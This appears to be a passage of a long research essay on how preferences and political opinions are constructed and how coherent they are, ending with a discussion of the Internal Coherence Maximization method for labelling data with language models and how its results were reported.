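Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced the classic evidence in 1971 with pairs of bets. One bet might give a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth to them. In the first experiment, 73% of participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people naming a price start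 from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds. They later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but confirmed it.

Asking a person to choose between two things and asking them to price each one are both sensible ways to find out which they prefer. Each method gives a fairly dependable ranking, but the two rankings are opposite. One of them may be correct, though we can't tell which from the answers. The person may also have had no ranking before being asked.

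Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that constructed preferences can still be orderly. They described six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and some chocolates, to 55 business students. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number, which are effectively random, into a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each product at that price, then stated the most they would pay. They had a real chance of having to buy a product based on their answers. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and nearly everyone valued the better wine above the ordinary one.

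In the next experiment, 132 people at MIT set the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no shop price to remember. After everyone heard a sample, some considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, the first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, in much the same proportions. They sat through the noise whenever their price was low enough, so they had plenty of chances to learn what it was worth to them, but the gap between the groups didn't close.

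These prices are direct evidence that coherent answers need not reveal a prior value. Each group's prices fit together, rising with the length of the noise and keeping their proportions from round to round. An analyst who saw only one group's prices would naturally conclude that people knew what the noise was worth to them and were reporting it. But one group's prices are 50% higher than the other's, even though people were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should not have differed before the experiment. At most one set of prices can match what the noise was worth to people beforehand, and no test of how well the prices fit together can identify it.

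Ariely and colleagues think people's prices are orderly because people remember the prices they have already named and set the next one by comparison. In a version with longer noises, a group that heard the ten-minute noise first asked $5.16 for it, while a group that heard it last, after two shorter ones, asked $7.15. For the shortest noise, people asked $3.78 if they heard it first and $2.01 if they heard it last. Each group adjusted sensibly from its own earlier answers. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembers all their past choices and avoids contradicting them will never be inconsistent, even if the first choice was arbitrary.

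Agreement between people can arise in the same way. In another experiment, groups of six to eight people bid against one another to be paid for hearing the noise. Bids within each group converged over the rounds, but on a level that depended on the number its members had seen at the start. People who had first seen a dollar were paid an average of 59 cents per noise, compared with 8 cents for those who had first seen 10 cents.

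The starting number didn't affect everything, however. At the end of one experiment, people ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding the milk had gone off, and the ranking had no significant relation to their social security numbers. Comparisons between similar products were also nearly unanimous. Plausibly, people knew which things they liked or disliked more, but not how much money that came to. If opinions work the same way, consistent answers about which of two programmes deserves more money would be better evidence of their values than consistent answers about how much each should get.

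The wording of a question can sometimes determine even whether people like or dislike something. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005) describes an experiment that asked some students whether they would pay to hear a professor read poetry, and others whether they would listen if someone paid them. The first group then offered to pay more for longer readings, while the second demanded more pay for them. Each group's prices were coherent, even though the first group treated the reading as a treat and the second treated it as a chore.

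Some of these results have held up better than others. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tried to repeat the product experiment in 2012 and found very little effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on how an earlier number shifts a later judgement, reports a typical effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. But the effect was smaller, or absent, when the number was random and when people had money at stake, and both were true of the keyboard experiment. So the gap between $16 and $56 is a poor guide to how far a random number usually shifts people's judgements.

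Another of the noise experiments suggests that people don't simply treat the offers as hints about how nasty the noises are. An offer that isn't random could be a reasonable hint, and a person offered 50 cents to hear a noise might infer that it is nastier than one for which the offer is 10 cents. But everyone in this experiment met the same three offers, 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order, so people who treated them as hints should have ended up wanting the same amount either way. For the final noise, those who had started at 90 cents wanted 63 cents, and those who had started at 10 wanted 45. The experiment had only 44 participants and needs repeating on a larger scale. However, the argument about coherence requires only that some irrelevant influence shifts a whole set of answers and leaves them in order, even if the effect is small.

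### Inferring preferences from answers that depend on the frame

Economists face this difficulty whenever they use people's choices to judge what is good for them. One response, proposed by Bernheim and Rangel (2008) in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, is to rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is framed. If Ruth picks private housing over public housing under every wording, the rule ranks private housing higher for her. If her choice changes with the wording, the rule gives no ranking.

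Rankings made this way can't be circular, and they don't require anyone to decide which frame is right. But they can leave almost all options unranked. Someone who favours A over B 95% of the time will eventually choose B, and the rule can then no longer rank the two for that person. A confusing question can have the same result. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to exclude choices that people made while misunderstanding their situation. In one of their examples, an American visitor to London looks left before stepping into the road, although the traffic is coming from the right. This is clearly a mistake rather than a preference, because everyone knows where the traffic comes from. In the disease problem, people in both groups understood the facts they had read, so there is no obvious misunderstanding to remove.

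Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, try to learn more about preferences by studying a population's answers. They rely on consistent choosers, people who would give the same answer under every wording tested, and treat that answer as the person's preference. Each person needs to see only one wording, provided that wordings are assigned at random.

Suppose that 70% of people choose A under the first wording and 40% under the second, and that, compared with the second wording, the first can only move people towards A. Then the 40% who choose A under the second wording would also choose it under the first, and the 30% who choose B under the first would also choose it under the second. The other 30% switch. Of the 70 in every 100 people who choose consistently, 40 prefer A, which is 57%.

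A's support in the whole population is 70% if all the switchers really prefer A, and 40% if they all really prefer B. These limits are the pollster's two original results. The single figure of 57% assumes that the switchers resemble the consistent choosers. The same arithmetic applies to the disease problem, where 22% would always choose the certain option, 28% would always gamble and half would switch. Consistent choosers favour the gamble by 56% to 44%, but support for the certain option among everyone could be anywhere between 22% and 72%.

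There is reason to think that switchers differ from people whose answers stay the same. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, gave people several variants of the disease problem and had them rate the certain option and the gamble separately. These ratings accounted for almost all of the wording's effect on people who were good with numbers, but for those who were less good with numbers, the wording had a large effect beyond what the ratings explained.

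Goldin and Reck developed ways to allow for such differences, which they illustrate with pension plans that enrol employees automatically unless they opt out. The basic idea is to do the calculation separately for each type of person. Here is an invented population that would produce the same 70% and 40%:

| | Always A | Always B | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people good with numbers | 35 | 10 | 5 |
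| 50 people less good with numbers | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| All 100 people | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Among consistent choosers, 35 of the 45 people who are good with numbers (78%) prefer A, as do 5 of the 25 others (20%). If switchers resemble the consistent choosers of their own type, about 4 of the 5 switchers who are good with numbers prefer A, and so do 5 of the 25 who are not. That brings support for A to 49 people in 100, so A no longer has the 57% majority it had among consistent choosers alone. This is probably a better estimate, but it still assumes that, among people who are bad with numbers, those who switch have the same preferences as those who don't.

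The assumption that the wording pushes everyone the same way may also not hold, since a phrase like "free market" attracts some people and repels others. Without that assumption, the same two polls are compatible with as few as 10% of people always choosing A, and A's share among consistent choosers could be anything from 57% to 100%.

The random wavering that Jenke and King measured causes more trouble, because the method depends on each person having one fixed answer to each wording. If everybody chose A with a probability of 0.7 under the first wording and 0.4 under the second, the polls would look the same but the population would contain no consistent choosers. Giving both wordings to the same people would help expose this, since 12% of them (0.3 × 0.4) would switch in the direction opposite to the push. The researcher would have to keep the two questions well apart, because someone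 who remembers the first answer and repeats it looks like a consistent chooser, as happened with the prices for the noise.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise an assumption behind much of this work. They argue that behavioural economists treat a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has complete and consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to undo the distortion. Infante and colleagues see no psychological evidence for any such agent. They consider a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. Even with unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control, this customer might find the cake more tempting when it is at the front. That isn't an error of reasoning, so removing all such errors may leave a preference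 that still depends on the display.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a more modest version of the practice, which uses the idea of purified preferences without assuming an inner agent. One can ask what a person would choose without a particular mistake, as with the tourist in London. Infante and colleagues (2016) replied in *On the Econ within* that Hausman's defence relies on the same hidden model. Hausman seems right when someone can name the mistake. If a respondent misread "million" as "billion", it is reasonable to ask what they would have said otherwise. The objection is much stronger when the only sign of a mistake is that the answers differ. Even if rationality requires the cafeteria customer to settle on one dessert, it doesn't determine whether that should be the cake or the fruit.

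It is also strongest against the least certain step in the 70/40 example, which is estimating what the whole population prefers. The 57% figure describes people who gave the same answer under both wordings, and it doesn't depend on there being an inner agent. Estimates for the whole population do depend on something like an inner agent, because even the range from 40% to 70% is only valid if each switcher really prefers A or B. If the switchers have no such preference, the full description is that 40% choose A, 30% choose B and 30% go with the wording, so whoever drafted a referendum question would have decided the result.

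## Measuring how far one opinion predicts another

Repeating or rewording a question examines one opinion at a time. If Ruth's view on an issue is still unclear afterwards, her views on other issues may help clarify it. A search for coherent labels uses such connections to infer each label from the others. How much it can reveal about her views depends on ideological constraint, which is how well one position predicts others.

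If two yes-or-no questions each divide the public evenly, the share of people who say Yes to both, *p*, equals the share who say No to both, so 2*p* of the public gives matching answers. The correlation between the questions, *r*, is 4*p* − 1, so someone who knows a person's first answer and guesses that the second will match it is right (1 + *r*)/2 of the time. (When *r* is negative, the best guess is the opposite answer, which is right (1 − *r*)/2 of the time.) In the invented public, where views on Social Security and taxes correlated at 0.6, the guess is right 80% of the time. At a correlation of 0.2, which is closer to what surveys of the public usually find, it is right 60% of the time, only ten points better than tossing a coin.

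When most people answer a question the same way, high accuracy can hide how little one answer helps predict another. If 80% of people say Yes to each question and the correlation is again 0.2, 64% of those who said No to the first still say Yes to the second, so the best guess is Yes for everybody. That guess is right 80% of the time without using the first answer.

### Candidates and voters in 1958

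Converse compared people running for Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the electorate. Both groups gave their views on domestic issues, such as federal aid to education, and on foreign ones, such as economic aid to other countries.

| Average correlation | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
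| Between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Converse used a coefficient designed for ordered answers, so the formula applies only roughly. It suggests that one domestic opinion would correctly predict another about three times in four for the candidates and three times in five for the public. Some links between opinions existed only among the candidates. For example, a candidate who wanted federal aid to education probably also wanted the country to be active abroad, but it was safer not to assume any such connection for an ordinary voter.

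He also studied how people talk about politics. In 1956, interviewers had asked a national sample to describe the parties and candidates in their own words. Only 2.5% relied on an abstract scale such as liberal versus conservative. Another 9% mentioned one but didn't rely on it much, or didn't clearly understand it. The largest group, 42%, judged the parties by how they treated groups such as farmers or working people. Another 24% credited or blamed a party for war, prosperity or a single policy, and 22.5% mentioned no policy.

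One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich. Yet he also felt strongly that private business should handle electric power and housing, the question on which Ruth wavered. Converse thought he would have answered differently if someone had told him what Socialists were expected to say. This is a guess about one man, but his answers to other questions didn't follow socialist doctrine either.

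Among the public, specific opinions hardly predicted one another. Converse used the comparison with the candidates to answer the objection that people may have well-organised opinions but be unable to describe how they are organised. If that were so, their specific opinions would still predict one another.

### Where the links come from

Converse identified logical, psychological and social sources of constraint, and thought the logical ones mattered least. People can hold conflicting positions, as Ruth does on the budget. Converse found that Americans who favoured more government welfare services also tended to be keener on cutting taxes. Logic may constrain opinions more once people have both ideas in mind. Converse describes an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students, without pointing out the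 connection. When the students answered again a week later, they contradicted themselves less.

Psychological constraint comes from a broad premise that seems to bind many opinions together. A person who believes in the survival of the fittest may feel that opposition to welfare follows, though it doesn't strictly follow, and people with similar premises often reach different conclusions. Converse's example is the Shakers, a religious community that withdrew from the world, dressed plainly and held property in common. The Shakers prized machinery and built a forerunner of the washing machine, whereas a visitor who knew the Amish would expect the Shakers to distrust machines.

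One social source is circumstance, since people in the same position in society have similar interests and hear similar things. Another is teaching. Very few people ever work out a wide-ranging system of beliefs, and everyone else receives it as a package and comes to see its contents as belonging together. Converse distinguishes knowing which beliefs go together from knowing why. He expected most Americans of his time to know that Communists were atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection.

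Much of constraint is therefore knowledge of which positions go together in a particular country at a particular time. Freeder and colleagues, following Converse, note that politicians often package issues together for mundane reasons, such as keeping an important group's support. In 1958, Republican candidates were slightly more likely than other candidates to support military aid abroad, because it was the one form of foreign involvement their party had come to accept. Packages also differ between countries. Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto compared 99 countries in 2019 and found that right-wing views on culture went with left-wing views on economics more often than with right-wing ones.

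People can know which opinions usually go together without holding all of them. *Voters use left and right political labels as mental shortcuts* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study by Sarah Lachance and Clareta Treger in which voters used the labels "left" and "right" to guess politicians' positions, even when their own positions didn't match the label they gave themselves. So Ruth calling herself a conservative may be better evidence of what she expects from conservative politicians than of her own view of taxes.

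Converse also thought that political commentators, probably less than 1% of the population, overestimate how many people share their sense of which opinions belong together, because they mostly discuss politics with one another. A base model probably gets much of its information about politics from text that such people wrote. Its links between issues may be accurate for them but too strong for everyone else, which is one way over-constraint could arise.

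### Better questions, longer scales and party labels

The weak links among the public's opinions partly reflect how interviewers asked the questions. In 1974, Norman Nie and Kristi Andersen reported that Americans' opinions had become much more tightly linked in 1964 and had stayed that way, which they attributed to more ideological politics. But in 1964 the Survey Research Center had also switched from asking people whether they agreed with a single statement to asking them to choose between two opposing positions. When John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus later gave the old questions to some people and the new ones to others at the same time, the new ones produced stronger links. This may be partly because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, and so look inconsistent when they agree with both a liberal statement and a conservative one.

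This objection weakens Converse's figures for the public more than his comparison between the public and the candidates, because the candidates answered similar questions. The questions weren't identical, though. One asked candidates about military aid in general but asked the public about keeping American soldiers abroad.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder found that averages of answers to many questions were steadier than single answers and correlated much more strongly with one another. They concluded that noise in single questions had hidden well-structured opinions. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, also think that the usual accounts exaggerate the public's incoherence.

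However, averaging should raise correlations even when single opinions are only loosely linked. If every pair of questions in an area correlates at *r*, the average of *k* of them correlates with the average of *k* others at *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). When *r* is 0.2, this gives 0.5 for averages of four questions and 0.71 for averages of ten. Averaging doesn't make any single answer easier to predict from another. The averages correlate more strongly partly because they leave out whatever is distinctive about a person's view of any one policy, even if the person holds that view firmly.

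In 2008, Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman studied change over time using American surveys from 1972 to 2004. The correlation between people's party and their position on an issue rose by about 0.05 a decade, while the correlation between their positions on different issues rose by only about 0.02. Supporters of the two parties were moving apart, but knowing someone's view on abortion still did little to help predict their view on health insurance.

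These two trends can both hold. If two issues are linked only because each is linked to party, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with party. If both of those rise from 0.2 to 0.35 over three decades, the correlation between the issues rises from 0.04 to only 0.12. So people can sort themselves into the party that fits their views, one issue at a time, without becoming very consistent across issues. Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy later extended the surveys to 2016 and found that the links between issues had tightened after 2004, so figures for constraint need a date as well as a country.

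### Dividing up the variation in answers

Weak links between issues could mean that people answer carelessly, or that they have real opinions in unusual combinations. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimates how much of each there is. It uses a survey by David Broockman, who put 13 policy questions to 1,137 Americans in January 2014 and questioned 513 of them again in late February. The middle option on each question was the existing policy, with the two parties' typical positions on either side and more extreme positions beyond those.

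The model treats an answer as the sum of three parts. The first is the person's place on a left-right line, multiplied by how strongly the issue depends on that line. The second is the person's lasting departure from what the line predicts on that issue, and the third is whatever differed at that interview. The first part can be estimated from the correlations between issues in one interview. The second interview separates the other two parts, because a lasting departure shows up both times.

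Averaged over the issues, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation in answers, stable idiosyncratic opinion for 42% and instability for 45% (the total is 101% because of rounding). So about three quarters of the stable variation in people's opinions was unrelated to their place on the line. Adding a second line, which lets people be left-wing on some kinds of issue and right-wing on others, raised ideology's share to 24% and left instability's share unchanged.

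Converting the shares into correct guesses shows more clearly how much this limits prediction. The table assumes that each question splits the public evenly, every issue has the average mix, and the parts follow bell curves, as they do in the model.

| What the guesser knows about a person | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Their answer on one other issue | 54% |
| Their exact place on the left-right line | 62% |
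| Their exact place on two such lines | 66% |
| Their place on one line and their lasting view of this issue | 77% |

A method that relies on links between issues can recover only the ideological part. In practice it would fall short even of 62%, because a dozen noisy answers give only an estimate of a person's place on the line. Doing much better requires asking the person about the issue itself, preferably more than once. A language model might pick up links that two lines don't capture, so 66% isn't a strict limit. But no method that uses only a person's other answers can predict a view unconnected to them.

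The mix varied a lot by issue. Opinions on Medicare and taxes were among the most ideological. Opinions on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, but the line barely predicted them. Anyone who used predictability as the test of a real opinion would dismiss these opinions, even though people gave the same answers two months running. Answers on trade unions were both unstable and unpredictable, as nonattitudes would be.

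People who knew more about politics had more predictable opinions. Ideology explained 23% of the variation in the more knowledgeable half of the sample and 12% in the other half. Instability was lower in the more knowledgeable half, at 38% compared with 51%. The two halves also seemed to organise their opinions differently. Views on guns and unions were the best predictors of other opinions in the less knowledgeable half, but among the worst in the more knowledgeable half.

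Lauderdale and colleagues applied a version of the model to answers that state legislators had given Broockman about some of the same policies. Ideology explained 55% of the variation in the legislators' answers, compared with 15% for citizens on those policies. This supports Converse's comparison, and a gap that wide is hard to attribute to the form of the questions.

The exact shares are less certain. With only two interviews, the researchers couldn't distinguish real changes of mind from noise. Ideology's true share may be lower, because the people who returned for the second interview knew slightly more about politics than those who didn't. But the fine gradations in the answers added noise, so the share may instead be higher. When the researchers recorded only whether people wanted policy to move left, move right or stay put, ideology's share rose to 20% and instability fell. The general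 picture also holds outside the United States. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), a book based on British panel surveys, finds that meaningful but idiosyncratic opinions are widespread in Britain and affect how people vote.

### Counting ideological people

The much-cited article *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) appears to contradict all this. It concluded that a single left-right line describes the policy views of 72.8% of Americans well.

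With at least 20 questions per person and some allowance for error, the researchers could estimate from patterns of answers whether each person was ideological, idiosyncratic or unsystematic. In their model, an ideological person's answers depend on a position on a line from liberal to conservative. Suppose three questions are ordered by how conservative a person must be to give the conservative answer, from most to least. A moderate might then answer liberal, liberal, conservative, but someone who answers conservative, liberal, liberal doesn't fit anywhere on the line. Unsystematic people have a 50% chance of giving either answer to any question. For each question, idiosyncratic people have some other probability of giving the conservative answer, and it is the same for the whole group. Among 285,485 respondents between 2010 and 2018, the model classified 20.7% as idiosyncratic and 6.5%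 as unsystematic.

Part of the contradiction disappears because the percentages measure different things. Fowler and colleagues count people whose answers fit the line better than they fit either alternative. Lauderdale and colleagues measure how much of the variation in answers the line explains. Everybody's answers could fit the line better than the alternatives even if the line explained only 14% of the variation. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that their ideological respondents have idiosyncratic views on particular questions. They also cite experiments in which changing people's position on one question didn't systematically change their positions on related ones. So even when one opinion predicts another, people may feel no need to adjust the second when the first changes.

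The model's weak point is its alternatives to the line. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a critique also titled *Moderates*, point out that the idiosyncratic group has only one set of probabilities, so it can describe only one combination of views. If that combination is left-wing on economics and right-wing on social issues, the model has to place people with the reverse combination elsewhere, and it puts most of them on the line, usually near its middle. Geometrically, the model compares how close each person is to a line and to two points, and the line passes close to more people simply because it is longer.

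Broockman and Lauderdale tested the model on invented respondents. In one group, each person had views in 15 areas, with no relationship between areas. None of these people were ideological, but the model classified 75% of them as ideological and 44% as ideological moderates. Broockman and Lauderdale also built artificial versions of the real surveys that kept the correlations between questions but generated everyone's answers by the same process. The model still classified about as many people as ideological in these versions as in the real data.

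This is a serious problem for the 72.8% figure. The true figure may still be well above zero, because tests on invented respondents can't measure how many real people the model has misplaced. Fowler and colleagues had also found that the idiosyncratic group shrank when they added a second line, and took this as a sign of more structure in public opinion. Broockman and Lauderdale think the second line just made the ideological category even broader. Answers from a single survey can't settle the matter, because a liberal view on abortion from an otherwise conservative person could be an error or a conviction. Asking the same people again would help to distinguish the two.

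### Opinions organised in other ways

In Fowler and colleagues' surveys from 2016 to 2018, 85% of the idiosyncratic group would ban late-term abortion and 93% opposed using Medicaid to pay for abortions, but only 19% opposed raising the minimum wage. This is a recognisable outlook, and many churchgoers of modest means would find nothing odd in it. It looks incoherent only to someone who expects opinions on abortion and wages to be paired as they are in the two American parties.

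Suppose that 60 people in 100 are either left-wing on both economic and moral questions or right-wing on both, and that the other 40 are left-wing on one and right-wing on the other. If each question splits the public evenly, economic and moral views correlate at 0.2. An analyst who assumed that everyone followed the majority's pattern would see weak constraint between the two views. The analyst would predict the second view correctly for the 60 and wrongly for all of the other 40, whose answers would look like noise. Someone who knew which pattern each person followed could predict the second view from the first every time.

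The sociologist Amir Goldberg developed relational class analysis in 2011 to find such groups, and first applied it to musical taste. It compares respondents two at a time, checking for each pair of questions whether the gap between one person's two answers resembles the gap between the other person's. Two people who agree on everything or disagree on everything follow the same pattern, because they treat the same questions as belonging together. For example, a committed socialist and a committed free-marketeer may share an understanding of what politics is about. The method then links people whose patterns match and divides the resulting network into groups.

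In a 2014 article, Baldassarri and Goldberg applied it to American election surveys from 1984 to 2004 and found three groups. The "ideologues" were consistently liberal or consistently conservative across issues. The "agnostics" had only weak links between their opinions. The "alternatives" were conservative on moral issues and liberal on economic ones, or the other way round. Over the two decades, the ideologues' opinions became more tightly linked, while the alternatives moved away from both parties' programmes. When the alternatives' moral and economic views favoured different parties, they often voted Republican.

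Groups like this could appear even if economic and moral views were unrelated. Half the public would then have matching views by chance, and half would have mixed ones. Sorting people by their answers would produce one group whose views always match and another whose views always clash, even though nobody followed a different logic. But income, religiosity and education help to predict who belongs to which group, which makes it more believable that the groups do reason differently. A poor and devout person has understandable reasons to want both redistribution and traditional morals, but those reasons come from the person's life and don't appear in a list of answers to policy questions.

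Feelings about a social group can also link a person's opinions. Broockman and Lauderdale, drawing on Converse, give the example of sympathy or hostility towards black Americans, which may connect a person's views on several policies and have no bearing on the rest. Someone who knew about that feeling could predict those views well, while someone who knew only the person's left-right position would find a few answers that didn't fit.

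## Running a search for the most coherent labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, a method for finding truth inside a model without using any labels. It searches the model's internal activity on a statement and its negation for a signal that makes one probably true and the other probably false. On average the signal was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly. But a character who agrees with a statement disagrees with its negation, so a character's opinion fits the same pattern. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method can find such an opinion instead of the truth.

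Wen and colleagues designed ICM partly to avoid this problem. The labels must still not contradict one another, but each must also be predictable from the others.

### The score

ICM gives every possible set of labels a score:

U = αP − I

P is the mutual predictability of the set. For each item, the program puts all the other items and their labels in the prompt and records the probability that the model gives to that item's label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the best possible P is 0, reached when the model can predict every label with certainty from the rest. I is the penalty for contradictions, and the user chooses the number α to set how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

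Suppose there are four claims to label: 5 + 5 = 10, 5 + 5 = 8, 3 + 4 = 7 and 3 + 4 = 9. The user supplies one rule, that two different answers to the same sum can't both be true. The probabilities below are invented.

| Labels, in that order | Probability of each label, given the others | P | I | U if α = 1 | U if α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
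| True, False, False, True | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 | −102.2 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |

The first two sets both obey the rule, so they differ only in predictability. The first scores better because all its labels are correct, and a model that has seen three correct labels can predict the fourth. The second is right about one sum and wrong about the other, so the model has no clear pattern to follow.

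The third set scores highest on predictability alone, because a base model continues patterns, and after three Trues another True is likely whatever the claim. The penalty is meant to stop such a set from winning. The third set breaks the rule once for each sum, and the published formula counts every clashing pair in both orders, so the set gets four penalty points, enough to put it last if α is 1.

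But Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, and the third set then scores highest again, because four points are small compared with a difference in predictability multiplied by 50. In practice, too, they found that maximising U still left many contradictions, so they made the search repair contradictions directly as well as penalise them.

### The search

A hundred True-or-False items have more than 10³⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to score. ICM builds up one set gradually. It starts by labelling a few items at random, usually eight. With no labels at all, the model has too little context to work out what the task is, and when the researchers started by labelling everything, the search often got stuck in a bad solution. The program then repeats four steps:

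1. Draw an item, which may or may not have a label already. Unlabelled items that could contradict an existing label get a much higher chance of selection, for example 100 times higher.
2. Give the item whichever label the model finds most probable in light of all the other labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the ways of relabelling the two items that would remove the contradiction, and choose the one with the highest score.
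4. Keep the changes if they raise the score. If they lower it, keep them only some of the time.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the third step with sums like those above. The set already contains 5 + 5 = 8 and 3 + 4 = 7, both labelled True, when the program draws 5 + 5 = 10 and labels it True as well, which contradicts the label on 5 + 5 = 8. Keeping the new label and changing the old one to False fits better with the correct label on 3 + 4 = 7 than the reverse, so the program makes that change. Without this correction, it might have rejected the correct label on 5 + 5 = 10 for contradicting a wrong one.

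The fourth step is simulated annealing, a standard way to keep a search from settling too early on a mediocre solution. If a change lowers the score, the program still keeps it with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the negative change in score. The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search, so the program becomes less likely to accept a worse score.

Each new label adds the logarithm of its probability, a negative number, to P. If the model predicts a new label at 0.9 and no other probability changes, then with α at 50 the score drops by 5.3. The program would accept that drop 59% of the time at the first step but less than 2% of the time at the thousandth. Lowering α to 20 raises the figure at the thousandth step to 19%. This fits Wen and colleagues' remark that a large α makes the search reject too many labels, which is why they sometimes cut it to 20 or 30. Late in the search,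 then, a new label should get in mainly by making the other labels easier to predict. Opinions with few links to the rest, such as the views on immigration and marijuana that Lauderdale and colleagues found to be stable but hard to predict, are unlikely to do that.

When the search ends, the labels serve as examples in a prompt or as data for further training, and the model then labels new items.

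### Tight combinations can beat common ones

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) compares mutual predictability with the ordinary probability of a whole set of answers. The ordinary probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on, so each answer depends only on those before it. Mutual predictability makes each answer depend on all the others, in both directions, which matters more for opinions than for sums.

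In their invented example, 30 of every 100 people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 have it on neither, and are split evenly among four combinations of other sauces. Mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, at 30% compared with 17.5% for each of the others.

If instead only four people in 100 have mayonnaise on both, and 24 choose each of the other four combinations, then mayonnaise on both is the least likely of the five by ordinary probability. But its mutual predictability is still perfect, because everyone who has mayonnaise on a burger also has it on fries, and vice versa. In the other combinations, the sauce on one food predicts the sauce on the other only half the time. ICM's score would therefore rank the least common combination first.

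Similarly, the opinions of a small group of committed ideologues could predict one another better than those of the much larger number of people whose views are only loosely connected. A real search might not end up with the ideologues' set, because it doesn't examine every set and because a prompt about what most Republicans think should make common answers more probable. But the formula itself doesn't score a combination higher for being common.

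### The original results

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. The model judged solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and answers to TruthfulQA questions, which people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. In the Alpaca task, it chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, and in the last task, it guessed which of two blog posts a man had written.

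| Task | Accuracy with no examples | With ICM's labels | With other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Alpaca replies | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person per item) |
| Author's gender | about 65% | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) |

On three of the tasks, ICM's labels were almost as useful as the gold labels. On Alpaca, they were somewhat better than labels from single human annotators. ICM's advantage over human labels was largest on the gender task, where the human guesses were right only 60% of the time.

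Accuracy doesn't fully explain why ICM's labels work. When Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's, the corrupted labels made worse examples. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because later steps of the search corrected them.

They then tried to build a chat assistant without human labels. An assistant's training usually relies on a reward model, which scores its replies, and they trained the reward model on ICM's labels instead of people's. In the 2025 version of the work, the resulting assistant, based on Anthropic's smaller model Claude 3.5 Haiku, won 60% of comparisons against one trained with human labels. A separate reward model, which Anthropic had used for another Claude model, judged the comparisons. Both assistants were weak by commercial standards. The public version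 of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer, won 92% of comparisons against the assistant trained with human labels.

The January 2026 revision used Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, and the results were less favourable to ICM. With about 5,000 pairs of replies, ICM's labels gave slightly better reward models than human labels when the model was Haiku, but worse ones on average when it was Sonnet. On two of the hardest sets of test questions, most of the reward models did little better than chance, while the Sonnet one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. It had apparently learned something from the human labels that the search could not draw out of the model. ICM did beat human labels when there were only 512 of them, which is the more relevant comparison if labels are scarce.

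### A taste for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and had a Claude model write pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun". The gold label always favoured the poem with that word, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM's labels matched the gold labels no more often than chance.

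This is expected, because nothing in the prompt or the training text connects good poetry with the sun. The result is also the most relevant one to Ruth, who opposes a bigger Social Security but wants higher taxes on the rich. That combination may be perfectly stable, and a friend could learn it by asking her, but the model has no more reason to link those two views than to link good poetry with the sun. The user might not notice that the search had missed such a preference, because labels that follow an ordinary idea of good poetry can also score high, and without gold labels the user has only the score to go on.

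### How much of the gain comes from the search

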